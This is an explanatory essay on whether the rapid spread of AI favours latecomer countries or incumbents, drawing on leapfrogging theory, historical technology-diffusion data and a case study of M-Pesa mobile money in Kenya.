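# Does the rapid spread of AI favor latecomers or incumbents?

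## What leapfrogging means and when a late start helps

Technological leapfrogging happens when a firm or country skips an older technology that the leaders used, adopts a newer one, and catches up with or overtakes them as a result. The usual example is the telephone. Many poor countries never finished the slow and costly work of laying copper lines to homes and offices, and went directly to mobile networks. Some then adopted mobile money without ever having had many bank branches. Since chatbots became widely available in late 2022, economists and development agencies have argued over whether artificial intelligence (AI) will allow similar leapfrogging or whether most of the gains will go to the current leaders.

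"Leapfrogging" has two meanings, and writers often intend only one of them. *AI and the Global Productivity Divide* (Chaar, Filippucci and colleagues, 2025), a paper by OECD economists, uses the word for skipping an earlier technology. *Leapfrogging in International Competition* (Brezis, Krugman and Tsiddon, 1993) uses it for a follower overtaking the leading country. A country can skip a technology without overtaking the leader. For example, it can skip landlines and remain as far behind the leaders in income as it was before.

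A latecomer is a firm or country that is behind the leaders in technology or productivity when a new technology arrives, and those leaders are the incumbents. The technologies that matter most here are general-purpose technologies, which people use across the whole economy and which keep improving and prompt further inventions. Steam power and electricity are the classic examples, and the World Bank's *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) puts AI in the same group. Such technologies usually bring their users little benefit without complements such as electricity, skills, data or good management.

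AI also comes in layers. The bottom layer is chips, which supply compute, the processing power needed to train and run AI models. The chips sit in data centers, and a few companies known as hyperscalers, such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google, run the very large ones. The next layer is the models. A frontier model is one of the most capable at a given time. An open-weight model is one whose developer has published its internal numerical values, so others can run and adapt it. The top layer is the applications that people such as nurses and shopkeepers use. A country can be strong in applications without having its own chips, data centers or models.

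### Why a follower might pass the leader

The oldest of the main theories comes from a 1952 essay on European industrialization by the economic historian Alexander Gerschenkron, reprinted in *Economic Backwardness in Historical Perspective* (Gerschenkron, 1962). He thought Marx was half right that advanced countries show backward ones their own future. But a backward country may also develop differently because it is backward. It lacks things that the leader had at the start, such as private capital and experienced entrepreneurs, and it may find substitutes for them. England industrialized largely through the market. Germany, which started later, relied on big banks to gather the capital, and Russia, which was further behind still, relied on the state. Late starters could also borrow advanced technology ready-made and build large plants, and when they succeeded they tended to grow in a sudden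 spurt.

Fishlow (2003), in a review of *Economic Backwardness in Historical Perspective*, points out that Gerschenkron's theory largely leaves out the many countries that stayed backward. Gerschenkron did treat Austria as a failure, but he built the argument around the successes. Fishlow adds that Gerschenkron gives too little attention to who controls the state that is supposed to step in. So backwardness gives countries a reason to look for substitutes, but some do not find them.

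Gerschenkron explained how a follower can move quickly, while Brezis and colleagues asked why the leader fails to move at all. Their model has two countries, Britain and America, with equal workforces and two products, food and manufactures. Output per worker in food is constant and equal in both countries. Output per worker in manufactures rises with practice. It is a function A(K), where K is everything the country has produced so far with a given technique, and it rises more and more slowly as the technique matures. Know-how spreads between people within a country but not across the border.

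Suppose people everywhere spend a share μ of their income on manufactures, with μ above one half, and Britain starts well ahead. Britain then makes all the manufactures, America grows all the food, and British wages are μ/(1 − μ) times American wages. If μ is 0.6, British workers earn one and a half times as much. As long as progress comes only from practice, this arrangement reinforces itself, because only Britain gets practice at manufacturing.

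Now a new technique appears. In equally experienced hands it beats the old one, but beginners do badly with it. British firms compare what beginners would produce with the new technique, A₂(0), with what their practiced workers already produce with the old one, A₁(K). The old technique wins, so they keep it. American firms pay lower wages, and they can undercut the British as soon as

A₂(0) / A₁(K) > (1 − μ) / μ.

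When μ is 0.6, the threshold is two thirds. Suppose experienced British workers make 100 units a week with the old technique, and beginners make 70 with the new one. A British firm that switched would lose 30 percent of its output at first. An American firm pays two thirds of the British wage, so it gets 70 units for the same wages that get a British firm about 67. The American firm can therefore enter the market with the new technique. Its workers improve quickly, while British workers are already near the limit of the old technique, so America may eventually overtake Britain.

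One might expect a far-sighted British firm to see this coming and switch early. In the model it has no reason to, because whatever it learns will leak to its neighbors; it does better to let them pay for the clumsy years and follow afterwards. Every firm reasons this way and nobody moves. (A government could in principle break the deadlock with a subsidy, a point that Brezis and colleagues mention and leave alone.)

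They list four conditions for leapfrogging. The wage gap must be large, the new technique must look poor to experienced producers, experience with the old technique must be of little use with the new one, and the new one must eventually be much more productive. Their historical example is the Netherlands, which was richer than Britain in 1700 but poorer by 1820. Dutch merchants were doing too well in shipping and banking to be interested in cotton spinning. Their other example was Japan, which they thought might be about to overtake the United States, but at comparable prices it never did.

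Carlota Pérez and Luc Soete, economists who study innovation, analyzed latecomers' chances in 1988 by following a single technology through its life. Pérez (2001), in *Technological change and opportunities for development as a moving target*, restates the argument. A technology passes through four phases from first innovation to maturity, and a weak newcomer has two decent chances to enter. The better one comes at the very beginning. Entry is cheap, markets and profits have room to grow, and at the start of a technological revolution much of the know-how is in the public domain, for instance in universities. Experience with older technologies may even be a handicap, because the management methods that went with it are going out of date. The other chance comes at maturity, when the work is so routine that unskilled labor can do it, but by then the plant is expensive, the market has stopped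 growing and little is left to improve.

In between, the early firms build up patents and experience with the product and its customers, and the window closes. Even the early window helps only countries with the right complements, which for Pérez include infrastructure and local customers who know what to ask for. Those complements may come from years of working with mature technologies, so a country may have to take some of the old steps in order to skip later ones.

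### A worked example

An example with invented numbers shows how equipment and complements have opposite effects. An old system costs 6 a year to run plus 4 a year for the equipment, while a new system costs 8 a year in all. The incumbent has already paid for its old equipment and cannot recover the money, so keeping the old system costs it only 6 a year. Equipment or software that still works and that its owner is slow to replace is called a legacy system.

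| | Latecomer: old system | Latecomer: new system | Incumbent: old system | Incumbent: new system | Who chooses the new system |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New system costs 8 | 10 | 8 | 6 | 8 | Latecomer only |
| Latecomer must also pay 3 for complements | 10 | 11 | 6 | 8 | Nobody |
| New system falls to 5, complements still cost 3 | 10 | 8 | 6 | 5 | Both |

In the first row, the late start helps. In the second, the latecomer lacks something such as reliable power or trained staff, and paying for it cancels the advantage. In the third, the new system has become so cheap that even an owner of working equipment switches to it. Everyone then has the new technology, but the latecomer still pays 3 more for it.

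The incumbent adopts the new system when its full cost, n, is less than the running cost of the old system, r. The latecomer adopts it when n plus the cost of the missing complements, c, is less than r plus the cost of the old system's equipment, e. Only the latecomer switches when n lies between r and r + e − c. If r is 6 and e is 4, that range runs from 6 to 10 with no missing complements, and from 6 to 7 when they cost 3. If the missing complements cost as much as the equipment the incumbent already owns, a late start doesn't help at any price of the new system.

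Even in the first row, the latecomer skips a stage without overtaking the incumbent. It spends 8 a year, while the incumbent spends 6. Once the incumbent's equipment wears out, the incumbent faces the same choice between 10 and 8 and switches too. A lasting lead requires another advantage, such as the cheap labor and early practice in the model of Brezis and colleagues.

### What works for the incumbent

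The example leaves out several forces that favor whoever is already large, including economies of scale. Training a model costs the same whether a thousand people use it or a billion, so a seller with more customers pays less per customer for training. Scale also helps the firms that buy AI. Chaar and colleagues note that using AI throughout a firm brings large fixed costs, such as training custom models and reorganizing production, and that firms in poorer countries are generally smaller and find it harder to borrow.

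Skill accumulates in the same places. The World Bank says the San Francisco Bay Area remains the leading AI hub because specialists attract firms and venture capital, the money pays for more research and start-ups, and these attract more specialists. In this respect AI fits the leapfrogging model of Brezis and colleagues badly. Their model requires experience with the old technology to be nearly worthless in the new one, yet the World Bank's list of leading AI companies includes Microsoft, Amazon and Google's parent Alphabet, which were all giants before chatbots arrived.

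Data and capital also favor incumbents. Developers train their models mostly on material in a few languages, so the products tend to suit users in rich countries first. The World Bank reports that the biggest American AI companies expect to spend more than $750 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026, which exceeds the annual output of many developing countries. Pérez's cheap early entry may still be possible for a start-up that builds an application on somebody else's model, but not for one that trains a frontier model.

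An established monopolist can also be slow to innovate because it already earns money from the old product, so it gains less than a challenger would from replacing it. Economists call this the replacement effect. Theorists have not settled how much it matters. In the work that Brezis and colleagues review, the monopolist still innovates first if the outcome is certain, but may make less effort than its rivals if the outcome is uncertain.

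### Who uses it, who earns from it, who controls it

Much of the disagreement about AI and latecomers comes from running three questions together.

Two measures describe who uses a technology. The adoption lag is the time between a technology's first use anywhere and its first use in a given country, which for steam was several decades. Depth of use is how widely and intensively people in a country use the technology once it arrives. A country can have a short adoption lag and still use the technology very little.

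Users of AI gain if they get more done or pay less. Sellers of chips, computing time, models and applications gain revenue, and their workers gain wages, but these sellers and workers are often in a different country from the users.

Whoever controls a service can raise its price, change its terms or cut it off. How much this matters depends partly on interoperability, the ability of rival services to work together so that users can switch between them or combine them. The World Bank's examples are UPI in India and Pix in Brazil, national instant-payment networks on which one provider can replace another without anyone rebuilding the whole system.

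A clinic in Ghana might read scans with an application that was written in Accra and runs on an American company's model in a European data center. The AI is used in Ghana, but the earnings are split among Ghana, the United States and Europe, and the American company controls the model. If the developers in Accra had instead chosen an open-weight model and kept a copy, its maker could not take it away, but they would still need a data center or their own computer to run it.

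### What the World Bank and the OECD economists conclude

The World Bank sees AI as a historic opportunity for the 6.8 billion people in low- and middle-income countries. It argues mainly that these countries have too few experts, such as doctors, teachers and farm advisers, and that AI can supply some of the missing expertise far sooner than training people could. Even its worst-case growth estimates are higher than the poor average of the early 2020s. It also sees less risk to jobs in poorer economies, where AI could automate less than a tenth of them, compared with more than a third in high-income economies. The Bank recommends that countries first adopt existing tools, then adapt them to local languages and conditions, and only then move on to building frontier models, which most countries cannot afford. It expects the largest benefits to come from adaptation. All this depends on electricity,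 internet access and schooling, and the Bank warns that countries could lose call-center work and become dependent on a few companies, mainly American and Chinese. By the middle of 2026, only one of the 25 low-income countries, Rwanda, had published a national AI strategy.

Chaar and colleagues, writing for themselves rather than the OECD, conclude that AI may widen the productivity gap between rich and poor countries. They divide the possible gain into three parts: how many people and firms adopt AI, how much an adopter gains on a given task, and AI exposure, the share of work in an economy that AI could do or speed up. They find no clear difference between rich and poor countries in the gain per task. Weak schooling, missing infrastructure and the price of AI relative to incomes reduce adoption in low- and lower-middle-income countries. Exposure is also lower there because more people farm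 and fewer work in knowledge-intensive services. They roughly estimate that a young workforce raises adoption by only 5 to 10 percent. They see limited scope for leapfrogging so far, because AI depends on the earlier technologies that a latecomer would hope to skip, such as computers, broadband and the electricity grid. They acknowledge that future versions may be easier to deploy, and that better health care, education and trade could bring larger gains in the long run.

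## Steam, electricity, computers and factory automation

New technologies have reached poor countries faster and faster. According to the World Bank, high-income countries began using steam engines about 80 years before lower-income countries adopted them widely. The delay was about 40 years for electricity and about 20 for computers and the internet, and chatbots have spread faster still. Yet most latecomers have fallen further behind over the past two centuries, so early arrival alone is not enough for them to catch up. Comin and Mestieri (2017) note in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* that average income in Western countries (among which they count Japan) was 1.9 times the average elsewhere in 1820 and 7.2 times in 2000.

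### Measuring arrival and depth

For most countries and technologies, nobody recorded the date of first use. The surviving records are yearly totals, such as the number of telephones or the amount of electricity produced, and they often begin years after the technology arrived. In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, Comin and Hobijn (2010) developed a way to infer the starting date from the shape of these series.

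When the amount of a technology in use, divided by the size of the economy, is plotted over time on a logarithmic scale, the curves for different countries look much alike. They climb steeply at first and then bend toward a gentler slope. A country that started later has the same curve shifted to the right, and the size of the shift gives the adoption lag. The bend indicates when the technology arrived because it depends on the logarithm of the years since arrival. Ten years after arrival, one more year adds about 0.1 to that logarithm, but after fifty years it adds only 0.02. So if two countries are otherwise alike, the one whose curve is still flattening quickly must have started more recently.

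Comin and Hobijn applied the method to 15 technologies in 166 countries and found that countries adopted a technology an average of 45 years after its invention, with shorter lags for newer technologies. Comin and Mestieri then used the same curves to measure depth of use. Some countries' curves stay lower than others' even after flattening out, and the vertical distance between the curves shows how much less those countries use the technology, after allowing for their lower incomes. They obtained 1,189 usable estimates from data on 25 technologies in 139 countries. The table gives their averages for eight of the technologies, with depth as a percentage of the Western level.

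| Technology | Invention | Average lag after invention (years) | Average depth of use (Western countries = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spinning spindles | 1779 | 130 | 83 |
| Steam and motor ships | 1788 | 110 | 75 |
| Telephone lines | 1876 | 49 | 34 |
| Electricity | 1882 | 47 | 48 |
| Cars | 1885 | 36 | 27 |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 | 55 |
| Mobile phones | 1973 | 14 | 48 |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 | 47 |

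These lags differ from the World Bank's because they start from the year of invention and average over both rich and poor countries. A lag also depends on what counts as arrival. The Bank gives a figure of 20 years for computers and the internet, but it also reports that internet use reached 3 percent of the population in developing countries only six years after it did in developed ones. The shortest lags are the least certain, because a technology invented in 1983 has not existed long enough to show a lag of 80 years, and only 42 countries had a usable estimate for the internet.

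The lags have nonetheless clearly shrunk, and they shrank faster outside the West. For each later year of invention, the lag was about 1.1 percent shorter in non-Western countries and 0.8 percent shorter in Western ones. But non-Western countries' depth of use relative to the West fell by about 0.5 percent for each later year of invention, so it is about a fifth lower for a technology invented fifty years after another. Comin and Mestieri assume that demand for a technology rises in proportion to income, but the yearly decline was still 0.44 percent when they dropped that assumption.

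The decline was not smooth. In the table, the gap is widest for cars, and it is narrower for computers and mobile phones than for landlines, which gives some grounds for optimism about digital technologies. Comin and Mestieri considered whether there had been a single drop around 1860 instead of a steady decline, and concluded that the steady decline fits better.

Comin and Mestieri estimate that differences in adoption lags and depth of use would together have multiplied the income gap between Western and other countries by 2.9 between 1820 and 2000, about three quarters of the actual increase. Late arrival accounted for much of the divergence in the nineteenth century, and shallow use for much of it in the twentieth. They do not try to explain why depth diverged, but they mention possible causes, including interest groups that use politics to limit a technology and missing complements,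 such as roads for cars and credit for buyers of equipment. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that depth of use also matters for which states become great powers.

*How do new technologies diffuse*, a later study by the UN's intellectual property agency, added newer digital and clean-energy technologies, bringing the total to 31, and found similar results. The average lag was 41 years, and developing economies used the technologies about 53 percent as intensively as advanced ones.

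*Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion*, by Comin, Hobijn and Rovito, reports a more hopeful finding. Within a typical technology, the gaps between countries close by about 4 percent a year, which would halve them in roughly 17 years. They close three times as fast for technologies developed since 1925 as for older ones. This is compatible with diverging depth of use, because a country can gain on the leaders while its use is still growing and then level off well below them. But Comin and colleagues also found that countries rank in much the same order from one technology to the next. The order would change more if latecomers often overtook leaders when a new technology appeared.

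### Arriving sooner and ending further behind

A hypothetical example shows how the two trends combine. Suppose each worker in a rich country and a poor country produces 100 units a year. Two new technologies appear in turn, and each adds 100 units per worker when used fully. The rich country uses each one fully as soon as it appears. The poor country waits 80 years for the first technology and then uses it at 80 percent of full depth. It waits only 20 years for the second but uses it at 40 percent.

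| | Rich country | Poor country | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before either technology | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| First technology, while the poor country waits (80 years) | 200 | 100 | 100 |
| First technology in use in both | 200 | 180 | 20 |
| Second technology, while the poor country waits (20 years) | 300 | 180 | 120 |
| Second technology in use in both | 300 | 220 | 80 |

The poor country waited 60 fewer years for the second technology than for the first, yet it ends up 80 units behind instead of 20. The shorter wait spared it 60 years at the widest gap, but its shallow use of the technology may continue indefinitely after the wait ends. If the country had used the second technology as deeply as the first, the final gap would have been 40.

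### Old factories, new motors

Even the leading countries need time to use a technology deeply. The best-known case is factory electrification, which the economic historian Paul David described in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). Central power stations opened in London and New York in the early 1880s, yet in 1899 electric motors supplied less than 5 percent of the power driving machinery in American factories. Their share did not pass half until around 1920, and the large rise in factory productivity came in the following decade.

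Much of the delay came from the buildings. In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned long iron shafts under the ceilings, and belts and pulleys connected the shafts to the machines. Machines had to stand near a shaft, so factories were often narrow and several floors high. All the shafts turned even if only one machine was working. The first owners to electrify usually replaced the steam engine with a large electric motor and left the shafts in place. This saved some fuel, but the work went on much as before.

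The larger gains came when factories gave each machine its own motor. They could then arrange machines in the order of production. The building could be a light, single-story one with overhead cranes and skylights, and a breakdown in one department no longer stopped the others. These changes required a new building and engineers who knew how to design it, so an owner whose steam-driven factory still worked had good reason to wait. David estimated that the growth of electric motor capacity could account for about half of the acceleration in American manufacturing productivity in the 1920s.

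Computers followed a similar course. The World Bank notes that they did not raise productivity right away, because businesses took years to change their workflows and management practices.

Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, in *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021), add that official statistics make such a transition look worse than it is at first and better than it is later. Suppose ten workers make 100 units a month. Their firm buys a new system and, for a year, takes two workers off production to redesign the work and train the rest. Output falls to 80, and measured productivity drops from 10 units per worker to 8. When the two return, the ten workers make 125 units, or 12.5 each. On a graph, measured productivity dips and then rises above its starting point, roughly in a J shape.

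Part of the dip is a measurement error. The two workers were producing a better way of running the firm, but statisticians count a new machine as investment and mostly leave out a reorganization. Later the error reverses, because the unrecorded asset raises the firm's output. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson estimate that including the unrecorded investment that accompanied computers and software would put the level of American productivity at the end of 2017 about 16 percent above the official figure.

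McElheran, Yang and colleagues found evidence of a similar dip with AI in *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (2025), which used Census Bureau data on American manufacturers for 2017 and 2021. Manufacturers that adopted AI in production lost productivity and profits at first. Those that had adopted it before 2017 and survived grew more strongly over time. Older businesses suffered most of the early losses, as one would expect if the difficulty is fitting a new technology into an old organization.

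### Starting without old factories

If old factories delay the gains, places without them should gain sooner, and some did. According to David, the American industries best placed to build factories around electric motors were those growing so fast that they needed new plants anyway, such as tobacco, metal products and electrical machinery. The cotton industry of the American South grew up decades after New England's, and a mill in Columbia, South Carolina, ran on electric motors from its opening in 1894. By the mid-1920s the South had more working spindles than New England, although low wages probably contributed more than electricity.

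In the early twentieth century, many Japanese workshops went straight to electric motors without ever owning a steam engine, as the economist Ryoshin Minami documented. Steam engines were too big and expensive for small workshops, but electric motors could be small. By about 1920 electricity supplied more than half of the power in Japanese manufacturing, about as early as in the United States, though Japan was still much poorer.

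India's cotton industry shows that a latecomer can start with modern machinery and still get much less out of it. India had no steam-driven mills to replace when the industry began in the 1850s, and its mill owners bought modern machinery from Britain. Yet in 1910 one New England cotton worker did as much work as nearly six Indian workers, according to the economic historian Gregory Clark in *Why Isn't the Whole World Developed?* (1987). Many Indian mills put more people on each machine. Clark ruled out differences in technology, management and training, and attributed the gap to local work culture. Other historians dispute this and put more of the blame on managers and labor relations.

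Japanese mills were no better than Indian ones in Clark's figures for 1910. Over the next 25 years, Japanese mills improved quickly while Indian mills improved little. A lack of old factories can't explain that difference, since both countries had started with imported equipment.

Platt Brothers, a British company based in Lancashire, sold textile machinery to mills in India and Japan. In 1929 it agreed to buy patent rights to an automatic loom from the Toyoda company in Japan, so by then at least one latecomer was selling technology back to Britain. Machine makers had little lasting control over their customers, because a mill owned its machines and could keep running them. A factory that bought electricity, by contrast, depended on its supplier every day, and foreign companies owned many of the early power utilities in much of Latin America and Asia.

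The World Bank makes a modern case for a fresh start, pointing out that firms set up around AI from the beginning avoid the costly adjustment that existing firms face. A new firm in a poor country avoids that cost but may still lack complements to AI, including electricity. The Bank reports that in 2024 nearly a third of rural schools in Sub-Saharan Africa still had no regular electricity supply.

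### Why firms skipped landlines but not computers

The telephone is the favorite example of leapfrogging, and a good one. Landlines spread through the United States and Britain over the twentieth century, and mobile phones took off only in the 1990s, as Ritchie (2026) describes in *Developing countries skip landlines and go straight to mobile phones*. The question is whether firms also skip stages with the technologies they use to make and sell things.

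Cirera, Comin and Cruz (2022), in *Bridging the Technological Divide*, looked for an answer in a World Bank survey of firms in 11 countries, from Malawi and Burkina Faso to Poland and South Korea. Firms reported which methods they used for particular jobs. To keep accounts, for instance, a firm might write figures by hand, use a spreadsheet or run specialized software. The responses show whether a firm with an advanced method also has the simpler ones.

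The survey observed each firm at only one point in time, so it could not show directly when firms adopted each technology. Cirera and colleagues therefore treated large firms as early adopters and small firms as late ones in *Bridging the Technological Divide*. If small firms had skipped landlines, mobile phones should be more common than landlines, and the gap should be smaller among large firms, because many of them would have installed landlines before mobile phones existed. The phone data fit this pattern.

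Most other technologies did not spread by leapfrogging. The Brookings article *Leapfrogging is rare* gives two examples from the same survey: clothing design, and the choice and display of goods in shops. In both, larger firms were more likely to use advanced methods, and firms adopted simpler methods before more sophisticated ones. Cirera and colleagues conclude that firms usually upgrade through small, continuous improvements.

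The test has a weakness, because part of the pattern may reflect which technologies suit firms of different sizes rather than the order in which firms learn to use them. A tailor with three employees, for example, may never need design software. Surveying the same firms again some years later would provide better evidence.

But comparisons between countries lead to a similar conclusion. Chaar and colleagues find that leapfrogging happened in communication technologies but not in advanced production automation. Lagging countries did not move to robots and other advanced machines without first acquiring computers and internet connections. In its summary of the firm survey, the World Bank also warns that most firms in developing countries are far from the technological frontier and may not know how far.

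Whether a latecomer can skip an earlier technology depends on whether the new one replaces it or still needs it. A mobile phone does the job of a landline, so its owner doesn't need a landline. A factory robot still needs a computer to control it, digital designs to follow, a steady power supply and somebody who can repair it.

How quickly a technology spreads also depends on who pays for its complements. Mobile networks need expensive masts and switching equipment, but the phone company builds them and spreads the cost over all its customers. Landline networks are expensive too, but *Bridging the Technological Divide* points out that adding a user costs less on a mobile network, since nobody has to run a wire to the building. The user buys a handset and some credit, and a shopkeeper can benefit from the phone on the first day. A factory that automates has to pay for most of the complements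 itself, and it may have to reorganize production before it gets much benefit.

### How far AI depends on earlier digital tools

Before chatbots, AI in firms looked more like factory automation than like the mobile phone. In *AI Adoption in America* (2024), McElheran, Li and colleagues used a very large Census Bureau survey and found that fewer than 6 percent of American firms were using technologies such as machine learning and machine vision in 2017. Firms that used AI also tended to have digital records and use cloud computing, which is computing power rented over the internet. One practical reason the records come first is that a system that predicts when a machine will break down has to learn from past breakdowns. A factory that records them on paper, or not at all, has nothing to train it on.

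More recent studies have found similar patterns. The World Bank says that firms that used more sophisticated technology before the AI boom, such as cloud computing, have adopted generative AI at much higher rates than others. Pulito, Pytlikova and colleagues (2026), in *Who Adopts AI?*, find that among firms that already use AI, the larger and more digitally mature ones deploy advanced technologies more broadly. They also identify workforce readiness as a key influence on adoption. These findings don't prove that the earlier tools cause the later adoption, because well-run firms may be quicker to take up both.

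Chatbots make AI use less dependent on earlier technology, because a user needs only a phone and a connection. In Nigeria, the World Bank found that about 40 percent of the firms it surveyed used AI in some form by 2025. Even among firms that keep their records mainly by hand, the share was 21 percent, mostly using chatbots on their phones. These firms still rely on earlier technology, since phones and mobile networks had to come first. The survey covers only registered firms with at least five employees, while most workers in poorer countries are in smaller businesses or work for themselves.

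Developing countries lag further behind the United States, in relative terms, as the uses of AI become more demanding. Across six developing countries (India, Jordan, Kenya, Mexico, Nigeria and Thailand), an average of 20 percent of firms had recently used a chatbot, compared with 34 percent in the United States. An average of 10 percent used AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, or used AI to automate their processes, compared with 24 percent in the United States. The six countries' average was therefore nearly three fifths of the American rate for chatbots and about two fifths for agents and automation. A chatbot can answer a question about pricing from general knowledge, but an agent needs access to sales and inventory records to reorder stock automatically.

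Basic digital tools are not enough by themselves either. The World Bank found that among firms with 20 or more workers, the six countries trailed the United States by only 6 percentage points on average in having a website, messaging apps and ordinary office software. But they trailed by 24 points in AI adoption, and by 48 points on an index of how sophisticated that use was, on which large American firms score 100. The World Bank also finds that AI use is more common among firms with better management, past innovations and access to export markets, which are harder to acquire than basic digital tools.

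One argument for optimism is that AI can help build some of the complements it needs, which has no close parallel in the history of the electric motor. According to research the World Bank cites, language models can now work directly from scanned documents, which makes digitizing records about 100 times cheaper than doing it by hand. A firm with paper ledgers might be able to photograph them instead of spending years typing them up. It would still need electricity, an internet connection and someone who can notice when the model misreads a figure.

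## Mobile money in Kenya

M-Pesa (M is for mobile, and *pesa* is Swahili for money) lets people keep money in a mobile phone account and send it to others. The Kenyan phone company Safaricom launched it in March 2007. Nine years later, 96 percent of Kenyan households had at least one user. After the mobile phone itself, M-Pesa is the standard example of leapfrogging. Economists have studied it closely and disagree about who gained.

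### How it works

Kenyans had improvised a form of mobile money with prepaid calling credit before Safaricom turned it into a regular service. Suri and Jack (2016), in *The long-run poverty and gender impacts of mobile money*, describe how someone in a city would buy credit and transfer it to a relative's phone, and the relative would sell it to a neighbor for cash, often at a discount.

Suppose a worker in Nairobi wants to send 1,000 shillings to her father in a village. She gives the cash to an agent, typically a shopkeeper who works for Safaricom on commission. The agent moves 1,000 shillings of electronic money from the shop's balance to her phone account. She enters her father's number and the amount in a menu on her phone, and he gets a text message when the money arrives. He goes to an agent near his home, transfers the electronic money to that agent and takes cash, minus a fee. Safaricom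 keeps its customers' deposits in trust accounts at commercial banks.

Each agent needs a stock of both cash and electronic money. A village agent whose customers mostly withdraw will run out of cash, while a city agent whose customers mostly deposit will run out of electronic money. So a second or third agent nearby makes the service more reliable, even if the first is only a few minutes' walk away.

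*Mobile Money and the Economy* (Aron 2020) describes mobile money as leapfrogging formal banking. Kenyans skipped bank branches, cash machines and cards, but banks still held the money. Many then got a bank account through their phones. By April 2015, more than 10 million Kenyans had M-Shwari, a savings and loan account that a Kenyan bank offered through M-Pesa.

### What M-Pesa still needed

M-Pesa needed a mobile network and customers with phones, and Safaricom already had both. Safaricom's dominance helped because customers could reach most of their relatives and friends on the same network. M-Pesa also needed agents, and by 2016 Kenya had 110,000 of them, compared with 2,700 cash machines. British aid covered part of the initial risk by giving Vodafone, a part-owner of Safaricom, £1 million to develop financial services for phones.

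The Central Bank of Kenya also helped M-Pesa by not applying banking rules to it. Opening an M-Pesa account took minutes, while opening a bank account could take weeks. Commercial banks lobbied for restrictions on M-Pesa but failed. In 2010 the central bank let the banks use shops as agents too, so they could compete.

M-Pesa failed in South Africa. Vodacom, the country's largest mobile operator, launched it in 2010 and hoped for 10 million customers within three years. It relaunched the service in 2014 and closed it in 2016, with only about 76,000 active users. South Africa's legacy banking system worked well enough that most people had little reason to switch. Most adults already had bank accounts, cash machines were common, and supermarkets offered cheap money transfers. Vodacom also had to work through a bank, and it never built an agent network like Safaricom's.

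Mobile money had few banks to compete with in Niger. The Gates Foundation's *The Impact of Mobile Money on Poverty* (2021) reports that half of households there were willing to pay to send money by phone, but that there were too few agents to complement the service. Kenya remains unusual. *Mobile Money*, a research review by Suri, Aker and colleagues (2023), concludes that use is still mostly limited outside the successful countries.

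### Did it reduce poverty?

M-Pesa's users tended to be richer and better educated than non-users, so a simple comparison of the two groups would exaggerate its benefits. Suri and Jack instead compared households that gained many agents nearby with households that gained few, whether or not they used the service. They first surveyed 3,000 households in 118 small administrative areas in 2008. In 2014 they collected data from 1,608, having dropped Nairobi, where too many families had moved away. They estimated the equation

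y = α + βΔA + φX + γ + ε.

Here y is an outcome in 2014, such as consumption per person, and ΔA is the increase in the number of agents within one kilometer of a household between 2008 and 2010. X covers the age and sex of the household head, α is a constant, and ε is everything else. γ is whatever households in the same area have in common, so including it means the equation compares households with others in their own area. The main estimate is β, the difference in y associated with one more agent.

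Each additional agent was associated with 1.2 percent higher consumption per person and a 0.7 percentage point lower rate of extreme poverty (living on less than $1.25 a day). For households headed by women, the figures were 3.1 percent and 1.5 points. A female-headed household that gained six agents was about 9 points less likely to be extremely poor than one that gained none. In the sample as a whole, 43 percent of households were extremely poor. Innovations for Poverty Action's press release *Simple Access to Mobile Money Lifted Two Percent of Kenyan Households* (2016) says that male-headed households saw no corresponding drop in extreme poverty, but the study itself found a smaller drop of 0.6 points per agent.

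Suri and Jack scaled up these results to reach their well-known estimate that M-Pesa had lifted 194,000 households, 2 percent of the Kenyan total, out of extreme poverty. The average household gained 4.7 agents, which at 0.7 percentage points per agent implies a fall of about 3.3 points in extreme poverty, and they applied that fall to roughly 6 million households. They consider the estimate a lower bound, because they assumed no effect in Nairobi, in the far north or among some of the families they had lost track of. But the 0.7 figure has a standard error of about 0.2, so a 95 percent confidence interval would run from a little under 100,000 households to about 300,000.

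The evidence that M-Pesa helps people through a crisis is firmer. In a 2014 study of 2,282 households, Jack and Suri found that after a setback such as job loss or crop failure, consumption fell by 7 percent in households without M-Pesa and did not fall in households with it. Users received more money, from more people and from further away. Alinaghi (2019), in *Risk sharing and transaction costs*, reanalyzed the same data with independently written code and confirmed the main results, but did not check the survey itself.

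### The dispute over the 194,000

Bateman, Duvendack and Loubere (2019), in *Is fin-tech the new panacea for poverty alleviation and local development?*, reject the poverty estimate, but some of their objections are weak. They say the study has no control group, but 55 percent of the sampled households gained no agents and serve as the comparison. They also say it ignores failed businesses. Nearly half of small Kenyan firms close within a year, but Suri and Jack measured consumption in every household they could find in 2014, including any whose shop had failed.

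Bateman and colleagues also suspect that agents moved to places that were already richer. Suri and Jack partly answer this. Safaricom was overwhelmed by applications from would-be agents and had little idea where those outside Nairobi were located. Rural consumption in 2007 also did not predict where agents would multiply. Households with a bank account in 2008 did gain about 0.4 more nearby agents than similar neighbors without one, but Suri and Jack checked 14 characteristics, so one such result could be chance.

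A bigger problem is that the average effect disappears when measured by the change in each household's consumption between 2008 and 2014. Only female-headed households show a clear gain by that measure, of 1.4 percent per agent. M-Pesa had been running for more than a year before the first survey, though, so the 2008 figures may already include some of the early benefit. Still, the estimate of 194,000 rests on poverty levels in 2014, and it would be more convincing if the changes in consumption also showed an average gain.

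The objection about displacement is also reasonable. Suppose a woman uses M-Pesa to open a shop and takes customers from an existing one. The study accounts for the loss if the other shopkeeper lives close to the same agents, because it lowers the average for well-served households. But if the other shopkeeper lives further away in the same area, the loss makes the comparison group poorer, and the study overstates M-Pesa's benefit. This could matter because Suri and Jack estimate that 185,000 women moved into business or retail as their main occupation.

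Debt is harder to judge. Bateman and colleagues point to the spread of instant phone loans, some of which are used for gambling. In a 2014 survey, female-headed households with more new agents nearby had higher consumption and were slightly less likely to have received a loan, so borrowing probably doesn't explain their gains. But much of the lending boom came after the survey.

Finally, people may have consumed more because better-off relatives sent them more money, a possibility that Suri and Jack acknowledge. Paul Gubbins, in *A close look at the long-term impacts of mobile money study*, suggests that money may have moved from male-headed to female-headed households. A transfer can lift the recipient out of poverty without making the country more productive, so M-Pesa could have helped many poor Kenyans while doing little to help Kenya catch up with richer countries. Gubbins also notes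 that the sample left out the poorest northern areas and heavily overrepresented towns.

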